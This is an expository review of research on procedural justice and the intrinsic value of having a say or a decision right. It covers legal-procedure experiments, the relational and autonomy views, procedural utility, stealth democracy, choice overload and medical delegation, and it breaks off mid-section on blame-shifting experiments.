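# Do people value having a say and deciding for themselves, apart from the results?

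## What it means to value a procedure apart from its result

People usually judge a decision by what it gives them. Many also seem to care about the procedure, such as whether they could speak first, whether the official treated them politely, and whether they could have made the choice themselves. MacCoun's (2005) review, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, traces research on the subject to the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran experiments on how people want disputes settled. Economists and political scientists have since taken up the subject too. Researchers disagree about whether people value having a say, or the power to decide for themselves, beyond the better results it may bring.

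### One award, two procedures

Suppose a burst water main does the same flood damage to two neighbouring houses, and the city pays each owner $6,000. Anna first had a half-hour hearing, where she showed photographs to the official who set the sum. Ben filled in a form and got a letter. A month later, Anna is more content than Ben. Several explanations fit, so the equal payments don't show that she values the hearing for itself.

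Anna may value the hearing because of its effect on the result. She may think it raised her award. If she believes she would have got $4,000 without it, she counts herself $2,000 ahead, while Ben, who wonders what he could have won by arguing, counts himself behind. Or she may care whether the award is accurate, and trust that $6,000 is the right figure because the official saw her photographs. Ben has no such assurance about his award.

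Another possibility is that Anna took the half hour an official gave her as a sign that the city respects her. Or she may simply have liked telling her story and having a say in her own affairs, and would have liked it just as much if the official had been visibly bored.

All of these could be true of her at once. But Ben might instead have been the happy one, because a hearing requires a morning off work and some people dread hearings.

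### Voice, control and decision rights

Anna had *voice*, the chance to state her views to whoever decides, whether or not they affect the decision. She would still have had voice if the official had decided on the $6,000 the day before and let her talk anyway.

Thibaut and Walker worked with a finer distinction. *Process control* is control over what the parties present to the decision-maker, meaning the evidence and the arguments. *Decision control* is control over the decision itself. MacCoun sorts the common ways of settling a dispute by who holds each, in idealized form:

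| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining between the parties | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | Shared with the mediator | The parties |
| Trial with opposing advocates | The parties | Judge or jury |
| Inquiry by an official | The official | The official |

Anna had some process control and no decision control.

Economists more often study *decision rights*, meaning the authority to make a given choice oneself. That choice may affect other people or only the person making it. In the experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), the holder's choice also affects another person. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) studies only choices that affect the chooser alone. Somebody who likes power over others might pay for the right in the first experiment and not care about it at all in the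 second.

A say or a decision right has *instrumental value* to the extent that it leads to better results. It has *intrinsic value* if it is still worth something when the results are the same. Much of economics has considered only instrumental value. Ferreira and colleagues, in *Freedom counts*, describe the standard approach as ranking a set of options by its best option, so adding a dish nobody would order doesn't make a menu more valuable. Others disagreed, including Sen (1997), who argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses.

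### Why the two values are hard to pull apart

Freundt and colleagues set the problem out in a small model. Let $\tilde V(x)$ be what a result $x$ is worth to a person, whoever picked it, and let $d$ be whatever extra worth, positive or negative, comes from picking it oneself. If somebody else picks, the person expects result $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$. Leaving out any fee, the gain from deciding oneself is

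$$\Big[\max_x \tilde V(x) - \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tilde V(x)\Big] + d.$$

The bracket is the instrumental value of the choice and $d$ is its intrinsic value. Someone who watches what people do sees only the total.

Suppose a concert is worth $50 to you and a play $30, and a friend who doesn't know your taste is equally likely to pick either. Leaving the choice to the friend is worth $40 on average, so the instrumental value of choosing is $10. If you would give up as much as $13 to choose for yourself, then $d$ is $3. But if you think the friend would pick the concert nine times in ten, leaving the choice to the friend is worth $48, the instrumental value falls to $2, and the same $13 implies a $d$ of $11. The division between $d$ and the instrumental value depends on what you believe about the friend, which an observer has to guess.

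Freundt and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveys and records of real-life choices cannot isolate intrinsic value, because almost any real choice also has instrumental benefits, which differ from person to person. Their solution is to offer only options that the person finds equally good. If the concert and the play are both worth $40 to you, the bracket is zero, and anything you would still pay to choose is $d$. This works as long as the person really does value the options equally, which an experimenter can only estimate.

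One could object that if Anna enjoys her hearing, the enjoyment is just another outcome. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, concede this if "outcome" means everything a person values. They reply that economists in practice mean instrumental things, mostly money, and that a separate name is justified if it helps to explain behaviour, as "transaction costs" did for costs that economists could already have counted. Their own term, *procedural utility*, means well-being that comes from how a result is reached and not from the result. The reply seems adequate for empirical work, because however we classify the enjoyment, we can still ask whether Anna would be as content with the same cheque and no hearing.

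A harder difficulty is that the procedure can change how people feel about the result. Frey and colleagues give the example of a worker whose pay falls after a weak year. If the method of setting pay was scrupulously fair, the worker has nobody else to blame, whereas an unfair method would offer an excuse. So a fair procedure can please people in itself and still make a bad result more painful. A researcher who adds satisfaction with the process to satisfaction with the result, as if the two were independent, will miss this effect.

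### Four kinds of evidence

**Fairness ratings.** Researchers use questionnaires to ask people how fair a procedure was and how well the authority treated them. The answers measure *procedural justice*, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made and how people are treated in the process. Ratings are the most direct of the four measures. Researchers can ask separately about influence, respect and accuracy, as Anna's case requires.

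The problem, in MacCoun's words, is that "talk is cheap". An interview answer has few consequences for the person giving it, and people may want to look like good losers. The questions also overlap in meaning, so someone in a generally contented mood may score the judge, the hearing and the award all highly. A correlation between these scores is then weak evidence of which one produced the others.

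An experimenter can offer people the right to make a decision and measure how much expected money they give up to keep it, an amount called the *control premium*. This measure has an advantage over ratings because an insincere answer costs the person something.

A premium can still come from something other than a taste for deciding. An overconfident person keeps the decision because she expects to choose better than the delegate would, so she thinks she is making money when she is giving it up. Another person pays to avoid the regret she would feel if she handed a decision over and the delegate botched it. It is unclear whether she values control or dreads a bad result, and she would pay the same premium in either case.

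Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) raise a more basic doubt in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, using an example from the economists Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma must divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel guilty leaving the friend with nothing when she could have shared. Secretly, she wishes somebody would take the decision away from her and give her everything. But if she is offered a delegate who will certainly do that, she refuses, because handing over the decision, knowing what will follow, is also a way of leaving her friend with nothing. An observer would say that Norma values her right to decide, even though she would much prefer not to have it.

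Norma's guilt depends on a friend losing out, so her case does not carry over directly to choices that affect only the chooser. But Bernheim and colleagues think the problem is wider, and they include work by Bartling and colleagues in what it affects. A person who decides whether to keep a choice is already choosing, so nobody can choose to have no autonomy. A control premium therefore measures how people value a decision when someone offers to buy it from them. It may be a poor guide to how they would feel if a government took the decision away.

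**Reported life satisfaction.** Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, typically on a ten-point scale. Researchers then compare the answers of people who live under different procedures, such as strong and weak voting rights. This avoids Norma's problem because nobody has to choose anything, and the answers can reflect how people feel about the process as well as what they got from it.

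But places with different procedures tend to differ in other ways too, which may include language, religion, and how people answer surveys. In some cultures it is bad form to call oneself very happy. Frey and Stutzer (2001), in *Beyond Bentham*, adjust for the main language of each Swiss canton, but researchers can adjust only for differences that someone has thought of and measured.

Bernheim and colleagues add that a single score depends on the wording of the question. They imagine a man, Norman, whose well-being consists only of hunger and tiredness, each scored higher when he feels better. He scores 3 on hunger and 6 on tiredness. If the word "happiness" makes him give hunger double weight, he will report a 4, and if "satisfaction" makes him give tiredness double weight, he will report a 5, even though his life is the same in both cases. The wording matters less when a researcher asks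 two groups the same question, provided that both understand it the same way.

Behaviour includes whether people obey a court order, pay a tax or vote. These acts matter in their own right, and a government deciding how to run its hearings may care more about them than about how people feel.

However, people can act for many reasons. A driver may keep to the speed limit because she thinks the police are fair, or because she fears a fine. A man may vote because he values having a say, or because his wife would ask whether he had voted. Obeying the law may also lead people to rate the police as fairer, since those who obey it for other reasons may have more pleasant dealings with the police. MacCoun also points out that some studies use the word "compliance" for an attitude, a stated willingness to accept a decision. That evidence should be grouped with the ratings.

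### Finding out what caused the difference

The best way to rule out rival causes is *random assignment*. Suppose the city has 400 flood claims and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the owner gets a hearing or a letter. A formula fixes every award in advance. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on whether an owner is cheerful, rich or trusting, the two groups will be much alike on average in these traits and in ones nobody measured. If the owners who got hearings end up clearly more content, the hearings caused the difference.

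The effect could come from the chance to sway the official, the half hour of attention, or the courtesy an owner receives at the hearing. To tell these apart, the city would have to vary one at a time, for instance by telling some owners beforehand that the sum is already fixed. Researchers can do this easily in a laboratory but rarely in a city, so much of the early research used students and made-up disputes. According to MacCoun, experiments are less realistic than most field studies but give surer evidence about causes.

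Where nobody can toss a coin, researchers often turn to *difference-in-differences*, which compares the gap between two groups in one setting with the gap between the same two groups in another. Say that Easton gives hearings to residents and Weston gives none. Landlords who live elsewhere get no hearing in either town. Everyone rates the handling of their claim out of ten:

| | Residents | Outside landlords | Gap |
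|---|---|---|---|
| Easton (hearings for residents) | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Weston (no hearings) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |

Easton's residents are 0.9 points happier than Weston's. But Easton's landlords, who had no hearing, are 0.4 points happier than Weston's too, so something else about Easton, perhaps faster payment, pleases everyone. Subtracting that 0.4 leaves 0.5 points for the effect of the hearings.

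This reasoning assumes that, without hearings, the gap between residents and landlords would have been the same in both towns. If Easton's officials also quietly give residents bigger awards, the 0.5 includes the effect of the extra money as well as that of the procedure. Frey and Stutzer use this design to compare Swiss citizens, who can vote, with resident foreigners, who cannot. Their inference also depends on whether the two groups share equally in the results of politics.

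### Four views

On the *instrumental view*, people want a say because they expect it to improve their results, so Anna would lose interest in a hearing that could not affect her award. On the *relational view*, they want a say because a hearing shows that they are respected members of the group. The *autonomy view* holds that making one's own decisions is itself a source of well-being, so Anna's hearing would be a modest substitute for settling the matter herself. Frey and colleagues define procedural utility to include both respect and autonomy, so evidence for it does not favour either of these views over the other. On the *delegation view*, many people want good results but would rather not be involved in getting them, and they would prefer Ben's letter if they could trust the city to pay the right sum.

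## Three explanations of why people want a say

Thibaut and Walker began by asking which of the two main Western ways of running a trial serves justice better. In an *adversary* trial, opposing advocates present the evidence, and in an *inquisitorial* trial, the court gathers it. An official with no client should be the more reliable investigator. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes an experiment in which people gathered facts for a court, some as one side's advocate and some as neutral investigators. The advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client. Yet people in the position of a litigant kept preferring the advocates, and the instrumental view came from Thibaut and Walker's attempt to explain this preference.

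### The instrumental view

Their 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*, reports a simulated trial for business espionage. Some of the accused believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some didn't know. Each had an adversary or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. According to a 1977 review by Diamond and Zeisel, both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversary trial. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) convinced 111 male students that they faced a charge they knew was false. Those who had an adversary trial thought it fairer than the others thought theirs, and found the verdict more accurate and less biased.

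Thibaut and Walker wanted to know what people liked about the adversary trial, so they varied its features one at a time. Disputants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on their side, and when they could pick the lawyer. Onlookers, who had nothing to win, cared only about having two lawyers.

The disputants seemed content to let a judge decide as long as they could choose what the judge heard. In other experiments in the book, students wanted a third party to have more control when time was short, when there was a standard for settling the matter, and when the two sides were competing.

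Thibaut and Walker explained this combination in a 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*. When a builder and a customer disagree about the bill for a leaking roof, every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. They will therefore not agree on the correct sum, and someone else, such as a judge, has to set it. But the judge doesn't know that the customer changed the plans twice. The builder does, and wants to make sure the judge hears about it. Controlling the evidence gives the builder some indirect control over the sum. Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, trace this reasoning to the social exchange theories of the time, which held that people's satisfaction depends mainly on what they get.

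It follows that people should care less about controlling the evidence when everybody gains from the right answer. Thibaut and Walker saw scientific disputes this way and recommended a neutral investigator for them, but they classed all legal cases as conflicts of interest. In Sevier's experiments, by contrast, the public saw a murder case about who committed the crime as mainly a matter of truth. People were also readier to accept a court's authority when its procedure suited the kind of dispute, as we would expect if they chose procedures for what those procedures can do.

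In *Procedure*, the most detailed of the early studies, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) recruited 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. In the case they used, Zemp accused Adams of assault, and ten pieces of evidence favoured Zemp while four favoured Adams. At each site, 96 students played disputants and 32 law students played the third party. A third of the disputants did not yet know which side they were on. The winner would get five dollars. Twelve cards described procedures that ranged from complete control by the decision-maker to plain bargaining. Half of the students rated how much they wanted to use each procedure, from −15 to +15. The other half rated the procedures on fifteen qualities, such as fairness, pleasantness and the time they would take.

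Students at both sites wanted a good opportunity to present evidence to a neutral person, but they disagreed about whether that person should decide the outcome. Chapel Hill students liked the adversary trial best and bargaining least. Hamburg students preferred mediation, with a representative for each side, and disliked letting a third party impose a decision.

The ratings give some support to the instrumental view. The procedures that students rated high on the stronger side's opportunity to present evidence were also the ones they thought most likely to reach the decision closest to the truth. This fits the view that people want to present evidence because it improves decisions, although a good overall impression of some procedures could have raised both ratings.

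Diamond and Zeisel doubted that such experiments could show which legal system is better. They thought the laboratory version of the inquisitorial trial was sometimes close to parody, because the judge learned things only by questioning the parties. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other and propose most of the evidence. The early studies of third-party control also ruled out compromise, which is how most real cases end. The participants were students, but there is now better evidence from *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, which reports a survey of 413 people with real civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They too preferred to have a third party in control and a lawyer to speak for them, and they least liked procedures in which they would talk freely with the other side. These preferences are more consistent with a wish to influence the decision-maker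 than with a general wish to talk.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal took a similar idea beyond the courtroom, to any occasion on which somebody hands out money, jobs or grades. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might judge the fairness of a procedure:

- Consistency: it treats people alike, and does not change from one month to the next.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker has no personal stake and does not cling to preconceptions.
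- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information and informed opinion.
- Correctability: somebody can reverse a mistake.
- Representativeness: it takes in the concerns of everyone whom the decision affects. Most researchers put voice under this rule.
- Ethicality: it fits people's moral standards, which would exclude bribery, for example.

Leventhal was largely speculating, but later studies supported the rules. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) counts four studies that compared how much the rules mattered to the people affected. Consistency came first in all four. The rules can also conflict. For example, a magistrate who fits each sentence to the offender will give different sentences for the same crime. Bobocel and Gosse note that Leventhal shared Thibaut and Walker's main assumption that people care about fair procedures because these are more likely to produce fair results.

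The instrumental view can also explain why people still care about the procedure after they know the result. Most people cannot check whether a verdict or an award is right, but they can see whether the judge listened, asked sensible questions and let both sides finish. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, set out such an argument, in which people use the fairness of the procedure to estimate how likely the court is to have found the truth and punished justly.

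### The relational view

A driver stopped for speeding may care a good deal whether the officer is polite, even if the fine is the same either way. The instrumental view doesn't easily explain this, because politeness is not evidence of how fast the car was going.

There were also signs of trouble in research on process control itself. *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness* reports an experiment in which 119 undergraduates had either a lot of process control or little. For some of them the decision was binding, and for others it was not. They judged the procedure fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the decision was binding. If people want process control only for its influence on the decision, one would expect them to want it less when the decision binds nobody. (Other experimenters have run the harder test, in which a say has no influence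 at all.)

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation in 1988. Their *group-value model* assumes that people get much of their sense of who they are, and what they are worth, from the groups they belong to. People infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. In 1992 Tyler and Lind extended this into a *relational model* of authority, which also covers why people accept some authorities as legitimate and defer to them.

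*The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) lists four elements of fair treatment: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Each gives a person a different kind of information.

Groups consult the members whose opinions count. So when an official asks Anna what happened to her cellar, she can infer that her opinion counts with the city. It doesn't matter much whether her answer changes anything, but the official has to appear to consider it. If he reads his email while she talks, she will infer that her opinion doesn't count.

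Neutrality means deciding on the facts and applying the same rules to everybody. Anna can hardly tell whether a single award is too low, but if the city uses a more generous rule for a richer street than for hers, she learns how the city ranks people like her.

Respect, meaning courtesy and attention to a person's rights, is the most direct sign of standing because it usually doesn't affect the award. An official could pay Anna in full and still show that he thinks little of her.

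People also ask whether the authority is sincerely trying to do right by them. This matters because they will have to deal with it again, and its intentions last beyond any single decision. If Anna believes that the official means well, she can attribute a low award to the rules or an honest mistake rather than take it as a judgement on herself.

To find out how people judge fairness outside the laboratory, in 1984 Tyler interviewed by telephone 652 Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. About half had called the police for help, and most of the rest had been to court or been stopped by an officer. Seven considerations each contributed separately to whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly. Some of them give some support to the relational view, including how hard the authorities tried to be fair, how honest they were, and whether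 the person had a chance to speak. Others, including the quality of the decision and the chance to correct errors, give some support to the view that people care only about results.

Most studies of voice give people a say and measure how they react. In *Social Identification Predicts Desires and Expectations for Voice*, Platow, Huo and colleagues (2015) instead asked how much people wanted a say. If people value a say as a sign of their standing in a group, they should want it more in the groups that matter to them.

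The researchers asked 186 Australian students with jobs how strongly they identified with Australia and with their workplace, and how much they wanted and expected a say in politics and at work. The students' desire for a say was moderate, averaging 4.2 for politics and 4.6 for work on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who identified more with their workplace wanted more of a say there, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation between identifying with Australia and wanting a say in politics was 0.21. Identifying with Australia did not predict wanting a say at work once the researchers controlled for the other measures, and identifying with the workplace did not predict wanting a say in politics.

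An employee who identifies with her firm probably also cares more about what happens to it, so the instrumental view could predict the same correlation. A second study avoids most of this problem by using groups in which nobody had a stake. The researchers gave 151 people a fake test of taste in painting and told them they belonged to a group that liked Kandinsky. Everyone listed five uses for a brick. They then received invented comments, supposedly from fellow members, that were mostly encouraging or mostly discouraging, and were told that their group had done better or worse than a rival group that liked Klee. They rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a say on public health and on encouraging creativity in groups, before finding out which subject they would get to speak on.

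People who identified more with the Kandinsky group had a stronger wish for a say about creativity (a correlation of 0.28), but identification was almost unrelated to wanting a say about public health (0.04). The wish for a say averaged 6.4 for creativity and 5.5 (the midpoint of the scale) for public health.

Platow and colleagues conclude that identifying with a group causes people to want a say in it. In their account, praise and success make people feel respected and proud, so they identify more with the group and want to speak on its business. The evidence for this causal chain is weaker than the evidence that identification and wanting a say are correlated. The researchers assigned praise and success at random, but they only measured identification, and they did so after asking whether people wanted a say. People who felt more respected by the group were barely more likely to want a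 say about creativity (a correlation of 0.05). Still, a general desire to speak would not easily explain these results, because people who identified more with the group wanted more of a say only on the group's own subject.

Platow and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which having a say had more effect on members whose place in the group was secure. This is puzzling on the relational view, because people who are unsure of their place have the most to learn from a hearing and so might be expected to value it most. Perhaps people value a hearing mainly because it confirms a standing they already believe they have.

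Defenders of the instrumental view can reply that somebody who watches for signs of respect may just be looking after her future results, since members whom the authorities respect may get better jobs, quicker help and the benefit of the doubt. This reply is hard to refute in a workplace, where people deal with each other for years. It is weaker for a single encounter that nobody will remember, such as the one with the traffic officer.

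### The autonomy view

However courteous Anna's hearing is, the official still decides, and on the autonomy view she loses something by that.

The psychological basis is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *self-determination theory*. According to the theory, people have three innate psychological needs: competence (being able to do things well), relatedness (having ties to others) and autonomy (acting of one's own will). Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, use it to explain why taking part in decisions might raise well-being whatever is decided. Calling autonomy a need is a stronger claim than saying that people like to choose. It implies that someone who says he doesn't mind a boss who decides everything might still be worse off, just as people can go short of sleep without noticing the effects.

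In Deci and Ryan's theory, people can act autonomously without making every decision themselves. A patient who understands a treatment and agrees with it acts autonomously even if the doctor proposed it, but a patient who gives in to pressure does not. The theory therefore supports the autonomy view less directly than it first seems to, because it predicts that people suffer when others control them, but not that they must always have the right to decide.

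Sen makes a philosophical argument, using the example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. Both go hungry, but the one who is fasting could eat. If someone emptied his kitchen, he would eat no less than before, but he would lose the option to eat. An economist who values a set of options only by the best one would miss that loss. Caring about who chooses can also lead people to prefer that someone else choose. In another of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it himself.

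Frey and Stutzer built an economic theory on ideas like these, tracing procedural utility to three sources. People may value the *institutions* they live under, such as the market for its freedom of choice and democracy for its political equality. They may enjoy an *activity* for its own sake, as gamblers do even though they lose money on average. And they respond to how *other people treat them*, including the intentions behind an act. Being knocked down in the street is worse if the other person meant to rob you than if he tripped. The relational view covers much of this last source, so the autonomy view depends mostly on the other two.

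Frey and Stutzer also point out that people who accept a worse expected result to keep making a decision themselves cause a technical problem for standard economics. Suppose a woman keeps control of her savings although she expects an adviser to earn her $200 more. An economist who assumes that she cares only about results has to infer that she prefers less money to more. When she takes the better paid of two otherwise identical jobs, he has to infer the opposite. Her preferences look inconsistent unless he allows that deciding is worth at least $200 to her. The experiments on control premiums test whether people really make such sacrifices.

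Frey and Stutzer also argue that a right can be valuable to people who rarely or never use it. Voting takes a few hours a year, but a citizen has the right to vote all year and can choose not to vote. They therefore suggest that the right may give people more of a sense of self-determination than voting does. They accept that procedures can also lower well-being, because deciding takes mental effort and some people dislike having to choose.

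### Can procedural utility explain anything at all?

The concept of procedural utility is so broad that it can be criticized as tautological. If Anna likes having a hearing, that counts as procedural utility, and if Ben would hate having one, that counts as negative procedural utility, so nothing either of them did could prove the theory wrong.

Frey and Stutzer reply that traditional economics is often just as tautological, since economists tend to assume that any change in behaviour reflects some change in costs or prices. This is fair but a weak defence, since both theories could be empty. Their better reply is that procedural utility becomes a useful concept when researchers specify beforehand the conditions under which it will appear. They did this when they compared Swiss citizens with resident foreigners, predicting that stronger political rights would raise the citizens' life satisfaction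 by more. The data could have contradicted this prediction. They also avoided circular reasoning by asking people how satisfied they were, instead of inferring satisfaction from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

The same standard should apply to the other views. One can always imagine that somebody hoped to gain a hidden benefit by speaking, or felt a hidden slight at not being asked. Each view is therefore testable only if it predicts cases in which people would stop wanting a say or would give up a decision.

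Four such cases separate the views fairly well, with some complications. On the relational view, a hearing without influence can please people only if the authority seems to listen seriously, because a hearing that looks like a show is insulting. An unused right can also have instrumental value, because its owner may want it in reserve (the "option value" that Frey and Stutzer find in Thibaut and Walker's account) and officials may behave better if she could use it. On Deci and Ryan's version of autonomy, a person can lose nothing by willingly handing a decision to a delegate who would decide better, so the prediction in the table comes from the stronger version, on which deciding is valuable in itself.

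| View | The say has no influence | The authority is an outsider | A delegate would decide better | The person never uses the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Worth nothing | Worth as much as before, if the outsider controls the same results | Hand the decision over | Worth something only as a reserve or as a check on officials |
| Relational | Still worth having, if the authority listens sincerely | Worth much less, because an outsider's treatment reveals little about standing in the group | Hand it over, if the delegate is respectful | Worth having as a mark of full membership |
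| Autonomy | Worth little, because the person decides nothing | No difference | Keep the decision if the loss is not too large | Worth having, because the choice stays with the person |
| Delegation | A waste of time | No difference, if the outsider is competent and honest | Hand it over gladly | Worth little, and a burden if others expect the person to use it |

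## The case that people would rather leave decisions to others

In the simulated trials, having a say took students a few minutes, and nobody held them responsible for the verdict. Decisions outside the laboratory often take longer, and people have to live with the consequences of bad ones. A defender of the delegation view can argue that people like having a say when it takes little time and carries no responsibility, but that many would rather leave slower or more consequential decisions to others.

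But people may hand over a decision for different reasons. Suppose Carla lets her brother pick the restaurant. She may be too tired to choose tonight, although she would object if he picked every time. She may trust him because he knows what she likes, and would take the decision back if her cousin were picking. Or she may dislike choosing restaurants so much that she would be glad never to have the right again. Only the last reason conflicts with the idea that people value decision rights, because in the first two cases Carla keeps the right to decide who chooses.

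### Politics out of sight

In politics, the best-known version of the delegation view comes from John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, two American political scientists. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they argued that most Americans want a government they could call to account if necessary but don't normally have to watch. They based this partly on a national survey from 1998, which included four statements:

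| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials should stop talking and take action | 86% |
| Compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles | 60% |
| Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions | 32% |
| Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions | 31% |

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse attributed these answers to people's belief that Americans broadly agree on what the country needs. If everyone wants the same things, debate looks like bickering, and a politician who keeps arguing is probably serving himself or a lobby. On this account, people most want decision-makers who care about the public and don't profit from their position. They sometimes call for more referendums and public control, but they want these as a defence against selfish politicians and would lose interest if they trusted them.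 On this view, Ben would ask for a hearing only if he suspected the city of cheating him. This is a strong argument for the delegation view because it explains away much of the apparent demand for a say.

The survey answers are weaker evidence than they look. A woman who thinks politicians never listen to her might well agree that they should stop talking, even if she wants a say herself. The statements are also all worded so that agreeing counts as support for stealth democracy, so anybody who tends to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out will look like a stealth democrat. To test this, Michael Neblo and colleagues wrote statements in favour of debate and compromise for *Who Wants to Deliberate, and Why?* (2010), and large majorities agreed with those too.

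Neblo and colleagues also gave people a real chance to join an online discussion of immigration policy with their own member of Congress. Far more people were willing than the stealth theory predicts. Interest was highest among those who take least part in ordinary politics, such as younger and poorer people. They concluded that many people stay away because they dislike politics as it is, and would take part if offered something better. This is good evidence against the claim that people don't want to be involved at all. But a discussion with a member of Congress is an unusual and appealing offer, and people who accept it once may not want a regular part in government.

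*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) disputes another of the theory's claims, that people want unselfish decision-makers. In November 2018, the researchers asked 1,500 Americans about three of the four statements, leaving out the one about business people. By their count, nearly one in four had the strongest preference for this kind of government. They then asked whether leaders must sometimes bend the rules for "people like you", attack their rivals' reputations, or shut down news organizations that undermine American values.

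Support for such leaders predicted stealth attitudes much better than dislike of political argument did. On scales from 0 to 1, people most uncomfortable with argument scored 0.08 higher on preference for stealth government than those least uncomfortable with it. The strongest supporters of protective leaders scored 0.38 higher than the weakest, after allowing for discomfort with argument and other differences. Among people who rejected such leaders, discomfort with argument made no difference to this preference. Some of the 0.38 may again come from people who agree with everything, since agreement raises the score on both measures. A liking for tough talk could also lead people to agree with either set of statements.

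Still, some of these people probably want a decision-maker who will fight for their side, not a neutral expert. They would presumably object strongly if the decision-maker came from the other side. They care a great deal about who decides because they care about who wins, and the instrumental view explains that at least as well as the delegation view does.

### Effort

The simplest reason to leave a personal choice to someone else is that choosing takes work. In a famous study published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance to an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display drew 60% of the people who passed it and the smaller one drew 40%, but only 3% of visitors to the larger display bought a jar, compared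 with 30% of visitors to the smaller one.

Later experiments often failed to find this *choice overload*. When other researchers pooled all the studies they could find, the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Some experiments found that more options put people off and others found the opposite. In a second pooled analysis, published in 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, and when people don't already know what they want (those who do can ignore the other options).

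Even where choice overload is real, it doesn't show that people want someone else to choose. When a shopper walks away from 24 jams, we can infer at most that she would rather not choose now or would like a shorter list.

### Regret and guilt

Medicine offers a better test, because the doctor usually does know more and the stakes can be high. Wendy Levinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that 52% of the 2,765 American adults they surveyed preferred to leave the final decision about their treatment to the doctor, giving up what Thibaut and Walker call decision control. But 96% still wanted a voice, in the sense that the doctor would offer them choices and ask their opinion.

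Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. They analysed 19 interviews held within a few months of the death. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, while doctors had made it in the ten French cases because French hospitals took the parents' consent for granted.

The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and one said she had no regrets about deciding because she hadn't decided. Yet parents in both countries had mixed feelings. Most of the Americans were glad to have taken part but also wished they had not had to choose. Some of the French were relieved that the doctors decided but still thought the doctors should have asked them. Parents in both countries wanted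 to know what was happening.

*Autonomy Gone Awry*, by Orfali and Gordon, drew on the same larger project as these interviews and also found that French parents were more satisfied with their babies' care and coped better with a death. But the countries differed in more than who made the decisions. For example, American parents saw a succession of medical teams, and French doctors gave less information about the alternatives. Nineteen interviews are too few to separate these influences.

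Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. In the first, 177 students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. If treatment continued, there was a 40% chance that she would die or survive with crippling brain damage, and if it stopped she would certainly die. Some students had to choose. Others read that the doctors had explained both options and decided to stop. A third group read that the doctors had decided to stop, with no mention of an alternative. About 71% of the choosers stopped the treatment, and the researchers compared these students with the ones for whom the doctors had decided, so that Julie died in every case. All the ratings ran from 1 to 9:

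| | Chose to stop | Doctors decided and explained both options | Doctors decided without mentioning the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Would rather have been in the opposite position | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Students who chose felt worse than informed students who did not, even though the choosers were more confident that the decision was right. But being spared the choice helped only when the doctors explained the alternatives. If parents react as these students did, a doctor who tries to protect them by making the decision and hiding the options may undo the benefit.

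The last row is harder to explain, because the choosers hated having to decide but had little wish that the doctors had decided instead. Guilt may have kept them from wanting to hand over the decision, as it did Norma. A parent who tells the doctors to decide has still made a decision about her child, and may feel that she has failed in a duty. She avoids both the decision and that feeling if the hospital never asks her.

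Botti and colleagues think choosers feel worse because they see themselves as the cause of the death. To test this, they had the doctors tell some students that nothing could be done but withdraw treatment. Without that remark, choosers scored 7.4 for negative feelings and the others 6.4. With it, the scores were 6.8 and 6.9. The gap disappeared, as the theory predicts, but only about half of the change came from choosers feeling better. The rest came from the others feeling worse, which the theory does not obviously explain. The students were also reacting to an imaginary baby, though their reactions resemble what the bereaved parents said.

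### Blame

People may want to avoid blame from others as well as their own guilt. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In their experiment, one person in a group of four chose between a split that gave everyone five points and an unfair one that gave nine points each to himself and a second person and one point each to the other two. He could also pass the choice to the second person, who had just as much to gain from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

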